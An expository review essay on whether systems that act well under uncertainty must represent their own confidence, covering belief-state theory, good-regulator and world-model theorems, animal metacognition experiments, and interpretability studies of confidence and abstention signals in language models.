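For negative values of d, the same figures apply to B. A machine that stores only d and follows the table plays perfectly. Its counter is a used representation, because moving it from 0 to 1 would make the machine answer at the lower penalty. But the machine has no concept of uncertainty. The sign of d gives its verdict about the world, and the size gives its chance of being right. Nothing marks the size as a fact about the machine. Psychologists would call this first-order confidence.

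The counter reads 0 before the first signal and also after five A-signals and five B-signals. If the sensor's reliability is known, the difference between these two histories doesn't matter. But suppose there was an even chance from the start that the sensor was broken and giving signals at random. A particular run of ten evenly split signals is (0.25/0.16)^5, or about 9.3, times as likely to come from a broken sensor as from a working one. One more A-signal should then raise the probability of A from 0.5 to only 0.53, whereas an A-signal at the beginning should raise it to 0.65.

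An optimal machine now has to keep both counts, which together carry information about its own sensor, much as McCarthy's robot needed information about its battery sensor. So the mathematics can require a system to carry information about itself when one of the hidden facts is about the system. Even then, two counters are enough for the task, and they no more contain a concept of reliability than one counter did.

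### Belief states in trained networks

The counter is a compact form of a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) notes that a predictor generally can't determine the hidden state exactly from its observations, and that the belief state is the sufficient statistic for optimal prediction, so no other fact about the past would improve the prediction.

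Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating it when the hidden state can change. If η is the current belief and the next token is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT(x) / ηT(x)**1**.

For each pair of hidden states, the matrix T(x) holds the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. In the counter example, where the hidden state never changes, the rule reduces to multiplying or dividing the odds by 4.

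This shows what an optimal predictor needs to know, but not how a trained network stores it, so Shai and colleagues looked inside transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained one on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The belief states of this process form a fractal when plotted, and a linear probe found the same fractal in the network's activations. A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's internal states still matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had represented differences between beliefs that didn't affect its next output but would matter later, as in the test with nine thresholds.

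The 2024 experiments showed that a network's activations carry information about beliefs, but not that the network uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested for this use by steering the network that had been trained on the three-state process. An ordinary regression probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, yet steering along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. The probe had put most of its weight on a direction in which the activations hardly vary. They also tried a probe with a penalty on large weights, and chose the strength of the penalty by its effects under steering. This probe read the beliefs with about 40 times the squared error, but steering with it mostly changed the predictions as Bayes' rule requires. So the network did use a belief state, although steering with the more accurate probe had not revealed it.

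The closest match to the counter is in Mohammadpour and Franke's *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026). They trained 45 tiny transformers, each with about 4,000 adjustable numbers, to predict a two-valued cause and two clues in any order. Each clue matched the cause 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the context. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), two agreeing clues should count twice as much as one, and two conflicting clues should cancel.

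The networks did this calculation in two steps. An early step recorded only which way the evidence pointed, if either, and a later step amplified this according to how many clues had appeared. When Mohammadpour and Franke altered the early state, the predictions for the cause and for the unseen clue shifted together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. In contexts where training had withheld the step from two clues to the cause, two agreeing clues counted for somewhat less than twice as much as one. No single number in these networks represented d, but the two steps together served the same function.

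It's less clear how far this applies to ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) used a hidden variable with eight possible values to steer the text one language model wrote, then trained a smaller model on that text. A probe of the smaller model identified the variable's current value 58 percent of the time, against 76 percent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was produced. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for such structures in large pretrained models and found only one candidate supported by both prediction and intervention. In all these cases, the beliefs are about whatever produced the text, not about the network's own uncertainty.

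### Regulators and models

The best-known attempt to prove that good performance requires a model is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They consider a system that produces events S and a regulator that produces events R, such as a room and its thermostat. S and R together determine an outcome Z. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible, which means the outcome is as predictable as it can be. They prove that in the simplest optimal regulator, R is a function of S.

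Suppose the regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the outcome that is more common overall would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator isn't optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and we can keep any one of them and drop the rest.

Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" proves much less than its title claims. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call those unnecessarily complex. The bigger problem is their very weak definition of a model, which requires only that the regulator's behavior be a function of the system's state. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls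 into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. A constant is a function of the hole's position, so the putter counts as a model of it. Thobani also rejects the internal model principle, a stricter successor from control theory that requires different states of the environment to correspond to different states of the controller. A bicycle's suspension spring meets that requirement because its length varies with the height of the ground.

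The proof has other weaknesses. A regulator that brings about the same disaster every time achieves minimal entropy, so it counts as optimal. Wentworth adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof assumes the regulator has access to the full state of the system, so a device that just copies its input would qualify. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg find no immediate use for the theorem in neural networks in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

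Wentworth's repair generalises the argument about the nine thresholds. The regulator receives some data, keeps a memory of it, and later learns which of many "games" it has to play. Suppose that for any two different probability distributions over the system's state, at least one game calls for different play. Then the smallest memory that allows optimal play is equivalent to the Bayesian distribution over the system's state given the data. This is a result about internal states, but it depends on memory being scarce, because a regulator with room to spare could store the raw data and do the calculation later.

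In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that covers every good regulator but uses a weaker notion of a model. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment, then a group of combinations within it that the pair never leaves once it has entered. When the agent is in state x, the observer can interpret it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with x in that group. They prove that these attributed beliefs always update consistently with what the agent senses. But the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a "belief" that never changes.

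The proof also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its temperature steady. Even then, the model the theorem attributes to the system is of its environment, so on this account a system can regulate itself perfectly without modeling itself.

### What competence reveals about the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a more demanding notion of a model: an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and with fixed probabilities. The agent receives a goal made of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and its success rate is never lower than 1 − δ times the best possible rate. They prove that anyone who can query the agent's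 policy, the rule that turns goals and past events into actions, can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, if an agent handles goals with up to 101 subgoals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, the estimated probability of a transition that happens 50 percent of the time is off by at most 10 percentage points.

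The proof offers the agent a choice between two first actions. If it starts with action a, it succeeds if the transition happens at most k times in a fixed number of tries, and if it starts with action b, it succeeds if the transition happens more than k times. A competent agent's first move shows which option is more likely to succeed, and the value of k at which the agent switches indicates the transition's probability. In experiments in a random environment with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate estimates even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

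This result holds only for agents that plan ahead. The same paper proves that when agents pursue only immediate outcomes, even optimal behaviour places no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The test with the −3 penalty is also a one-step decision, but there the 0 for declining gives a fixed point of comparison.

The transition probabilities that describe an environment include the effects of the agent's own actions. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. The better choice depends on how likely the robot's repair is to work, so a robot that chooses well must carry information about a capability limit. The theorem does not require it to represent the limit as its own. If a repair works 30 percent of the time, the robot can follow the same policy whether the cause is its weak gripper or a rusted bolt on the machine.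 It would need to know the cause to predict how well a stronger robot would do.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the policy. It doesn't show that the agent plans with this model, or what the agent knows. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the true state, provided that their success rate stays above half the best possible one. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After the first choice between a and b, such an agent can do no better than move at random, and it may achieve the goal without registering that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, it need not know the underlying world at all. So an agent can achieve a goal without noticing, and I see no reason in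 the mathematics why it would have to notice departing from one.

### Probabilities that an observer supplies

An older family of results assumes that an agent's preferences are consistent, rather than that its actions succeed. Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, such as never preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the agent behaves as if it assigned probabilities and maximised its expected utility. A system that answers a question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but declines when the penalty is 4, behaves as if its chance of being right were between 0.75 and 0.80. A lookup table that lists "answer" or "decline" for each question and penalty could make the same choices without calculating any probability.

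Savage's theorem is therefore weaker evidence for the prerequisite claim than the abstention rule is, because it doesn't require the agent's probabilities to fit the world. A perfectly consistent agent could act as if it were 99 percent certain of every answer, and its choices would then carry no information about which answers were right. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

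For goals and ethical constraints, the theorems require less than they do for uncertainty and capability limits. The agents in *General agents contain world models* receive their goal as an input at every step, so they never have to store it. If a user states a goal once and the text then disappears, the reasoning about the nine thresholds applies, so the agent's state must differ between goals that will call for different actions. But the agent need not compare the goal with what it has been doing. An observer could express an ethical constraint by leaving forbidden outcomes out of the good set, but a machine that can't produce any output would then always satisfy a rule against disclosing patients' records.

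These results support the claim that a system that acts well must carry certain information, and that this information is a used representation where it decides what the system does. They don't show that the system needs metarepresentation, because they constrain only behaviour, and a counter or a large enough table can match the behaviour of a system that thinks about its own uncertainty. Rewarding explicit reports wouldn't change this. An engineer could make the counter print "I am only guessing" whenever d is 0. The printed sentence would be about the machine, but the proof would require only that the machine's internal state differ between d = 0 and d = 1.

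## Tests of confidence in animals and people

Monkeys can't say when they are unsure, so psychologists have to give them a way to act on their uncertainty. They usually use an opt-out test, which lets the monkey skip questions, much as some quizzes let a language model decline to answer. Macaques learn to skip the hard questions. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether this shows that macaques represent their own uncertainty.

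### Skipping the hard questions

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, describe a test that the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues gave to macaques. The monkey judges, for example, how densely dots fill a picture or which of two lines is longer. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a dull time-out, and choosing a third symbol skips to the next trial. Most macaques chose this symbol more often as the judgement became harder.

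A monkey could do this by learning which pictures tend to bring time-outs, without knowing anything about itself. Robert Hampton made this explanation less likely in 2001 by testing memory instead. A macaque saw a picture and, after a delay, had to find it again. On some trials it could skip the test for a less attractive food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that accuracy fell as the delay grew and the monkeys skipped tests after long delays, yet they stayed accurate at long delays when they could choose whether to take the test. The rule "skip after a long delay" can't explain that accuracy, because monkeys following it would have skipped tests whether or not they remembered the picture. Something that differed between trials with the same delay must have guided them. Holding the delay fixed rules out delay as the cue, just as holding obscurity fixed rules out obscurity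 when testing a language model.

The rewards and penalties matter too. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (2018), monkeys saw a series of pictures and then had to choose between two of them according to their order. A right answer earned two food pellets, a wrong one led to a time-out, and skipping the test earned one pellet. A guess earns one pellet on average, the same as skipping, so only the time-out makes skipping better than guessing. On a third of the trials the monkeys had to take the test, and they did worse on these than on the tests they chose to take.

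Even this comparison has a weakness, because an animal may skip when its attention or motivation lapses. The tests it takes will then go better even if it has monitored only its own drowsiness. The animal also either answers or skips, so the experimenter never gets both an answer and a sign of confidence from the same trial. Kornell, Son and Terrace got both by having monkeys bet after answering. The monkeys saw six pictures, tried to pick one of them out of a set of nine, and then touched one of two icons. One icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

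### Risk, feelings or thoughts about thoughts

Carruthers, who holds that people know their own attitudes mostly by interpretation, thinks the monkeys need no thoughts about their thoughts. Beliefs and desires vary in strength. If a monkey's beliefs that a picture is dense and that it is sparse are about equally weak, neither gives it much reason to answer, so its desire to avoid a time-out determines what it does. Carruthers also suggested that some animals have a gatekeeping mechanism that holds back action when two plans are nearly tied. Opponents replied that a mechanism for assessing whether other processes will produce a right answer is already metacognition.

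Carruthers and Williams reject this reply because metacognition, as psychologists define it for people, must be about another mental process as well as control it. Attention controls perception, but nobody considers it metacognitive. In their own account, the monkey imagines the outcome of each option, expects a time-out if it answers, and prefers to skip. Both sides therefore accept that the monkey's behavior is guided by a representation that carries information about its chance of success, and they disagree only about metarepresentation.

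The philosopher Joëlle Proust takes a position between them. Proust (2019) points out that thinking "I know this" requires the concept of knowledge, but she doesn't think metacognition has to take this form. A feeling of uncertainty can make an animal hesitate or look again even if the animal has no concept of uncertainty. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* gives an example of a rule such an animal might follow: if you can't easily remember something, look for more information. The animal doesn't have to represent the rule, but the cue that triggers it must be private, such as how easily a memory comes. Carruthers and Williams reply that a non-conceptual perception of a colour still represents the colour, so a non-conceptual feeling would have to represent the animal's own thinking to count as metacognition. The remaining dispute is over whether the feeling is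 about the memory ("this is faint") or about the world ("this will go badly").

Capuchin monkeys had seldom made good use of the option to skip a trial, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and Ritchie suspected that capuchins just cared less about risk. When experimenters offered six possible answers instead of two, which cut the success rate of guessing from 50 percent to under 20, the capuchins began to skip hard trials, as Carruthers and Ritchie's explanation predicted. But a monkey that monitored its own uncertainty would also have less reason to skip when half its guesses were right.

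A test on people separates the two accounts better. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* argues that if people can solve the monkeys' tasks without metacognition, monkeys might too. Nicholson and colleagues (2019) gave autistic and non-autistic adults a monkey-style test and also asked them to state their confidence in words. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. The autistic adults did as well as the others on the monkey-style test but worse at stating their confidence, and skill at reading other people's minds predicted performance only on the second task. Carruthers and Williams concede that people might have two separate kinds of metacognition, but then the monkeys' skill would be unlikely to be an early form of the human one.

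The best evidence on the other side comes from interfering with monkeys' brains. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, review studies in which disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex separated monkeys' memory or perception from their judgements about it, so that they knew an answer but behaved as if they didn't. Hampton (2019) also concludes that some monkey metacognition seems to rest on introspection of private states. The separation between memory and judgement is hard to explain if confidence is just the strength of the memory, but easier if the disrupted area weighs risks, which would fit Carruthers's view. A similar doubt applies to a study in which researchers inactivated the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain. The monkeys skipped more trials but judged the pictures as well as before, and they may simply have become more cautious.

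Artificial networks can learn to opt out of difficult choices, as animals do. In one test, a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, and on half the trials it can choose a small but certain reward instead. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes a network trained on the same task. Like the monkeys, the network took the certain reward more often when the motion was weaker or briefer. The paper treats this confidence as a form of metacognition, but the task did not require the network to represent its own decision as a decision.

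Recent work with apes leaves the same gap. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024), an experimenter hid a grape under one of two cups, either in view of the chimpanzee or behind a screen. After the chimpanzee chose a cup, the experimenter replaced the other cup with half a grape and let it choose again. For a chimpanzee that hadn't seen where the grape was hidden, the first cup was worth half a grape on average, so swapping removed the risk without lowering the expected reward. The experiment supports the conclusion in the paper's title, but a chimpanzee could pass the test by representing that the grape might be in either place, which is a thought about the grape rather than about its own knowledge.

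### Confidence in a rat

The most direct evidence about what a confidence signal does comes from rats. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues had rats sniff a mixture of two odours and sort it by the stronger one. Many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in predicting rewards, fired at rates close to those predicted by mathematical models of confidence. The more confident a rat should have been, the longer it was willing to wait for its reward.

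Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, then tested whether rats use the signal. After a right choice, water arrived within 0.5 to 8 seconds. After a wrong choice nothing happened, and the rat had to decide when to give up. The experimenters also withheld the water on 10 to 15 percent of right choices to see how long the rat would stay. If C is its probability of being right, its best waiting time is

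τ ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ],

where τ is 1.5 seconds, which sets how quickly the water tends to arrive, and κ is the rate of reward it could earn by moving on. The waiting time therefore rises with the logarithm of the odds of being right, the same quantity that the two-state counter tracks. As long as it is worth waiting at all, quadrupling the odds adds about 2.1 seconds.

The rats' behaviour fitted this model well. Lak and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of four rats with a drug. The rats sorted odours as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but they waited less after right choices and longer after wrong ones. So the region holds or passes on a representation of confidence that the rats used to decide how long to wait.

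It is less clear whether this is metarepresentation. Lak and colleagues call the region's role second-order, but their model computes C from the distance between the perceived mixture and the 50:50 boundary, the same signal that determines the choice. They also think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together and then relays the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found something similar in monkeys. Just before the response, neurons that support a decision about moving dots also carry information about whether the decision is correct.

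### What people get wrong about themselves

People can tell an experimenter how sure they are, but Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. People who take the monkeys' opt-out test say they opted out because they knew they were unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that being unsure may have been enough to make people opt out, and that they may have worked out the explanation afterwards.

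Asher Koriat (1997) found that when people judge how well they have learned something, they may rely on cues such as its familiarity instead of inspecting the memory itself. According to Subias and colleagues, monkeys do this too, and they over- or underestimate their performance when indirect cues, such as how similar the pictures in a test look, mislead them. These errors suggest that the animal does more than read off the strength of its memory, but they also show that good judgements about oneself can come from ordinary facts about the question.

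Some people with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, can discriminate objects well above chance but can't tell which of their answers were right. The signal that guides their choices doesn't inform their confidence. A representation that one process uses may therefore be unavailable to another.

### Noticing an error after answering

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out what a system needs to judge its own answers. Suppose that a stimulus moves left or right with equal probability. The observer receives a noisy signal X, which is centred on −1 for left and 1 for right with a standard deviation of 1, and answers "right" if X is above 0. In a first-order system, the same X determines confidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the answer is correct is

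1/(1 + e^(−2|X|)),

which can't fall below 0.5. If the signal had favoured the other answer, the observer would have given that answer. Such a system can be unsure, but it can never conclude that it has probably just made a mistake.

In a second-order system, one signal drives the answer and another, partly independent one feeds the judgement of it. The judging process sees its own signal and the answer, and infers how the deciding process is likely to have performed. An observer with the noise level above answers correctly 84 percent of the time. If the errors in the two signals are unrelated, then after the answer "right" the odds that the stimulus really moved right are

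e^(2X) × 0.84/0.16,

where X is now the second signal. If X is 0, the system is still 84 percent confident, purely because of its record. If X is −1.5, confidence drops to about 21 percent, and the system has noticed its error.

Noticing an error requires a second-order system only if no more evidence arrives after the answer. For example, a first-order observer might receive a signal of 0.2 and answer "right" with 60 percent confidence. If a second signal of −1 then arrives, the total becomes −0.8, and confidence in the answer falls to 17 percent. The observer has noticed its error just by continuing to watch the stimulus and remembering what it answered. Fleming and Daw treat this as a separate, postdecisional model.

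*Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions* (2021) describes a task in which people tend to settle on an answer before the evidence ends and keep using later evidence to judge their confidence. In *Metacognition in human decision-making*, Yeung and Summerfield (2012) conclude that confidence and error detection both rely on processing after the decision, within the systems that made it. However, Fleming and Daw doubt that further accumulation of evidence can explain all error detection, because people detect some errors so quickly.

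The rats in Lak and colleagues' experiment waited longer on easy trials than on hard ones when they were right, but less long when they were wrong, as if they had noticed their easy mistakes. This is even weaker evidence of self-monitoring, because Fleming and Daw show that a first-order system produces the same pattern. When a stimulus is clear, the system errs only if its signal barely crosses the boundary, and a signal that close to the boundary gives low confidence.

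A better test is whether people's own actions affect their confidence. Only the second-order model predicts that people who answer before rating their confidence will be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and less confident overall, than people who rate first. In an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people who answered first were better at telling the two apart, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. Two studies from 2020 had conflicting results. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports better discrimination between right and wrong answers in two experiments and lower confidence in one of them. *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* reports higher confidence and no better discrimination.

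Even a clear result would leave some doubt about metarepresentation. Fleming and Daw stress that an observer would use the same second-order calculation to judge somebody else's answer. The system has to estimate how reliable the answerer is, but nothing in the calculation identifies the answerer as the system itself.

### Controls for language models

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) apply these lessons to language models in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the model must not be able to pass the test using the input alone. This serves the same purpose as requiring private cues in animal tests. The second is that the model's report must come from a second-order representation of its own states.

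To check the first condition, Singh and colleagues give the same task to a simple classifier that receives only the input. In one earlier experiment, a model was given false claims, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to predict a label computed from its own activations. The label recorded how strongly the model favoured the answer it had learned in training. Llama 3-70B was right 46 percent of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48 percent. The classifier, given only the numbers that encode names such as "France" and "Rome" before the first layer, scored 50 and 57 percent. Singh and colleagues suspect that it detects how common the names are. Like Hampton's monkeys, a model has to do better than a rule based on how hard the question looks.

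Experimenters can also use forced trials with models, by making a model answer questions it would have declined and checking whether it does worse on them than on equally obscure questions it chose to answer. Other studies alter a model's activations and ask whether it notices. Singh and colleagues add a condition to these studies in which only the prompt is unusual, since a model might otherwise pass just by detecting that something is odd.

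None of these controls establishes the second condition. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model uses to hedge or correct itself, and that experimenters can separate from its usual trigger. Neuroscientists have to infer most of this from behaviour and partial recordings, whereas researchers can read and change every activation in a language model with open weights.

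## Experiments that read and alter confidence signals inside language models

The first studies of confidence in language models mainly showed that the models contain information about how likely their answers are to be correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models' output probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, and they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Neither result shows that a model uses this information when it generates a response.

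In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues tested whether a model uses its internal signals of what it knows. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many directions, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Some directions responded when the model recognised a name, and others when it didn't, for example when it had no facts about an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent facts about unknown names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The directions came from the model before chat training, yet they controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

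In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A name that is familiar but has few facts attached can therefore lead the model to make something up.

Whether a model recognises a name is only a rough guide to whether it can answer a question about it. A model may recognise Frank Rosenblatt but not know who won the award named after him in 2010. Familiarity with a name is also hard to separate from the name's fame. Three studies from 2026, all led by Dharshan Kumaran at Google DeepMind, looked instead for a confidence signal about a particular answer.

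### The newline after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, rate its confidence in its own earlier answers to trivia questions. The prompt gave the question, the answer and a newline character, followed by an instruction to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:", and the model's next token gave its rating.

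The newline is a good place to look because its activations can depend only on the tokens up to that point, which include the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. Changing those activations should therefore raise or lower the rating if the model works out its confidence automatically and stores it, but not if it does so only on request. The last token of the answer is less useful because its activations also have to represent the answer itself.

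To find a direction for steering, Kumaran and colleagues averaged the newline's activations over the 25 answers with the highest ratings and subtracted the average for the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were right, so the direction couldn't have come from a difference between right and wrong answers. Adding it at the newline raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. The earlier peak at the newline suggests that the signal forms there and reaches the colon later.

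Patching tests whether one position holds enough information to restore a lost confidence rating. The experimenters replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, which lowered high ratings to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations only at the newline, in a single layer. This recovered 24 percent of the lost confidence at layer 25, while the same restoration at the next token recovered none.

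The swap experiment copied the newline's activations from one question to another. Ratings fell when a confidently rated answer received activations from a doubtful one, and rose in the opposite case. These shifts exceeded the general disruption caused by swaps between answers with similar ratings. Since the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, the copied activations must have carried information related to confidence. That information might still have been about the topic's obscurity, because a model's doubtful answers probably come from more obscure questions.

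Attention is the step in which a token takes in information from earlier ones, and researchers can block it between any two positions to trace how information moves. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, the same as a control. Blocking its attention to the newline changed about 21 percent, mainly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20 percent, mainly at layers 22 to 28. So information flowed from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

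The original prompt had more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon. Blocking the direct link between the two had no effect, apparently because the information could still reach the colon indirectly. Half the ratings changed when no later token could read the last token of the answer, compared with 20 percent when only the newline could read it.

The model's confidence ratings might simply reflect how readily it produced the answer. The usual measure is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Six summaries of the log-probabilities, including the mean and the minimum, together explained 10 percent of the variance in the ratings. Activations at the newline explained another 38 percent. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, which would make its confidence second-order.

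The 10 percent figure is slightly weaker evidence against a first-order signal than it looks. Ratings are noisy, and when Gemma rated the same answers in two different set-ups, one set of ratings explained only 40 percent of the variance in the other. Token probabilities are also a crude measure of how strongly a model favours a fact, because the probability can be spread across different wordings of the same answer. A first-order signal could therefore exist that these six summaries miss. But the newline clearly carries more information than the probabilities do, and Gemma uses that information.

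### Declining to answer

A confidence rating doesn't show whether confidence also affects what a model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using an opt-out test inspired by the animal experiments. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options per question. For the question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, the options were Linus Pauling, Kazuo Tanaka, "Golden Gate" and Michael Sugeno, with Sugeno's first name given incorrectly.

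In the first phase, GPT-4o had to answer 1,000 questions and got 63.7 percent right. The experimenters measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions. The model could not yet decline to answer, so this confidence measure could not be a by-product of deciding to decline.

In the second phase, GPT-4o saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline when no answer was clearly correct. It declined 56.6 percent of them, answered 30.0 percent correctly and got 13.4 percent wrong. Its first-phase confidence was a much better predictor of which questions it declined than their general difficulty, their subject matter or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text. It was as likely to decline as to answer at a confidence of 77 percent, which Kumaran and colleagues call its implicit threshold.

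Declining to answer below 77 percent confidence is optimal on a test where a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs about 3.35 (0.77/0.23). On such a test, GPT-4o's 30 right and 13.4 wrong answers per 100 questions would have scored about −15, so it would have done better to decline everything. It would have scored this low because its boundary was gradual, and it often answered when its confidence was well below 77 percent and declined when it was above. The threshold summarises a tendency, and the model need not contain anything that represents the number 77.

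The third phase used steering, which requires access to activations, so the experimenters switched to Gemma 3 27B. They derived a steering direction by comparing 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored its best answer over declining with 25 on which it favored that answer only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. It declined 66.5 percent of questions when steered to one extreme along this direction, 7.0 percent at the other extreme, and about 28 percent without steering.

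A statistical analysis attributed 67 percent of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26 percent to a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. The 67 percent is less informative than it sounds, because the analysis measured the shift as the change in the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of declining. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so that gap determines whether it declines. The steering direction was derived from the same gap, so it may partly have pushed Gemma towards or away from option 5 regardless of whether it could answer the question correctly.

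Accuracy supports this more modest reading. Gemma got 59.2 percent of its answers right when steering made it decline two thirds of the questions, and still got 53.7 percent right when it answered 93 percent of them. Steering seems mostly to have changed how willing Gemma was to answer, as inactivating the pulvinar may have done in monkeys.

The models' verbal confidence ratings provide better evidence that something beyond output probabilities affects their decisions to decline questions. GPT-4o, Gemma and two other models rated in words how confident they were in their first-phase answers. These ratings correlated only weakly with confidence from output probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4), and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet each measure helped predict which questions a model would later decline, even after controlling for the other.

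In the fourth phase, the experimenters told the models to estimate their confidence silently and decline if it was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100 percent. GPT-4o declined more as the threshold rose and as its first-phase confidence fell, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80 percent, it was as likely to decline as to answer at a threshold of only 46 percent.

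The same instruction had little effect on Gemma. It declined fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent, and only about a third above that. The experimenters then had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma declined more than 80 percent of questions at a threshold of 100 percent. They kept the paraphrase that made Gemma decline most often at that threshold. With this wording, both the threshold and Gemma's first-phase confidence predicted its choices. Selecting the wording this way guaranteed that the threshold would predict them, but not that confidence would.

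The two wordings meant the same thing, and the earlier phases had already shown that Gemma's confidence could influence its decisions. So the signal was available, but Gemma did not use it under the first wording. In the two-by-two test, this is a case of representation without reasoning, which is consistent with the prerequisite claim. A model that breaks a rule about its own uncertainty may still represent that uncertainty well, so breaking the rule is not enough to show that the representation is absent.

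### Noticing wrong answers

Fleming and Daw showed that a purely first-order system can't conclude that it has probably just made a mistake. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the signal at the newline lets a model reach that conclusion. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, then saw each answer again, replied Y or N to say whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It always chose its most probable token, so random sampling couldn't explain a changed answer.

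Gemma approved 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first attempt to 79.2 percent on the second.

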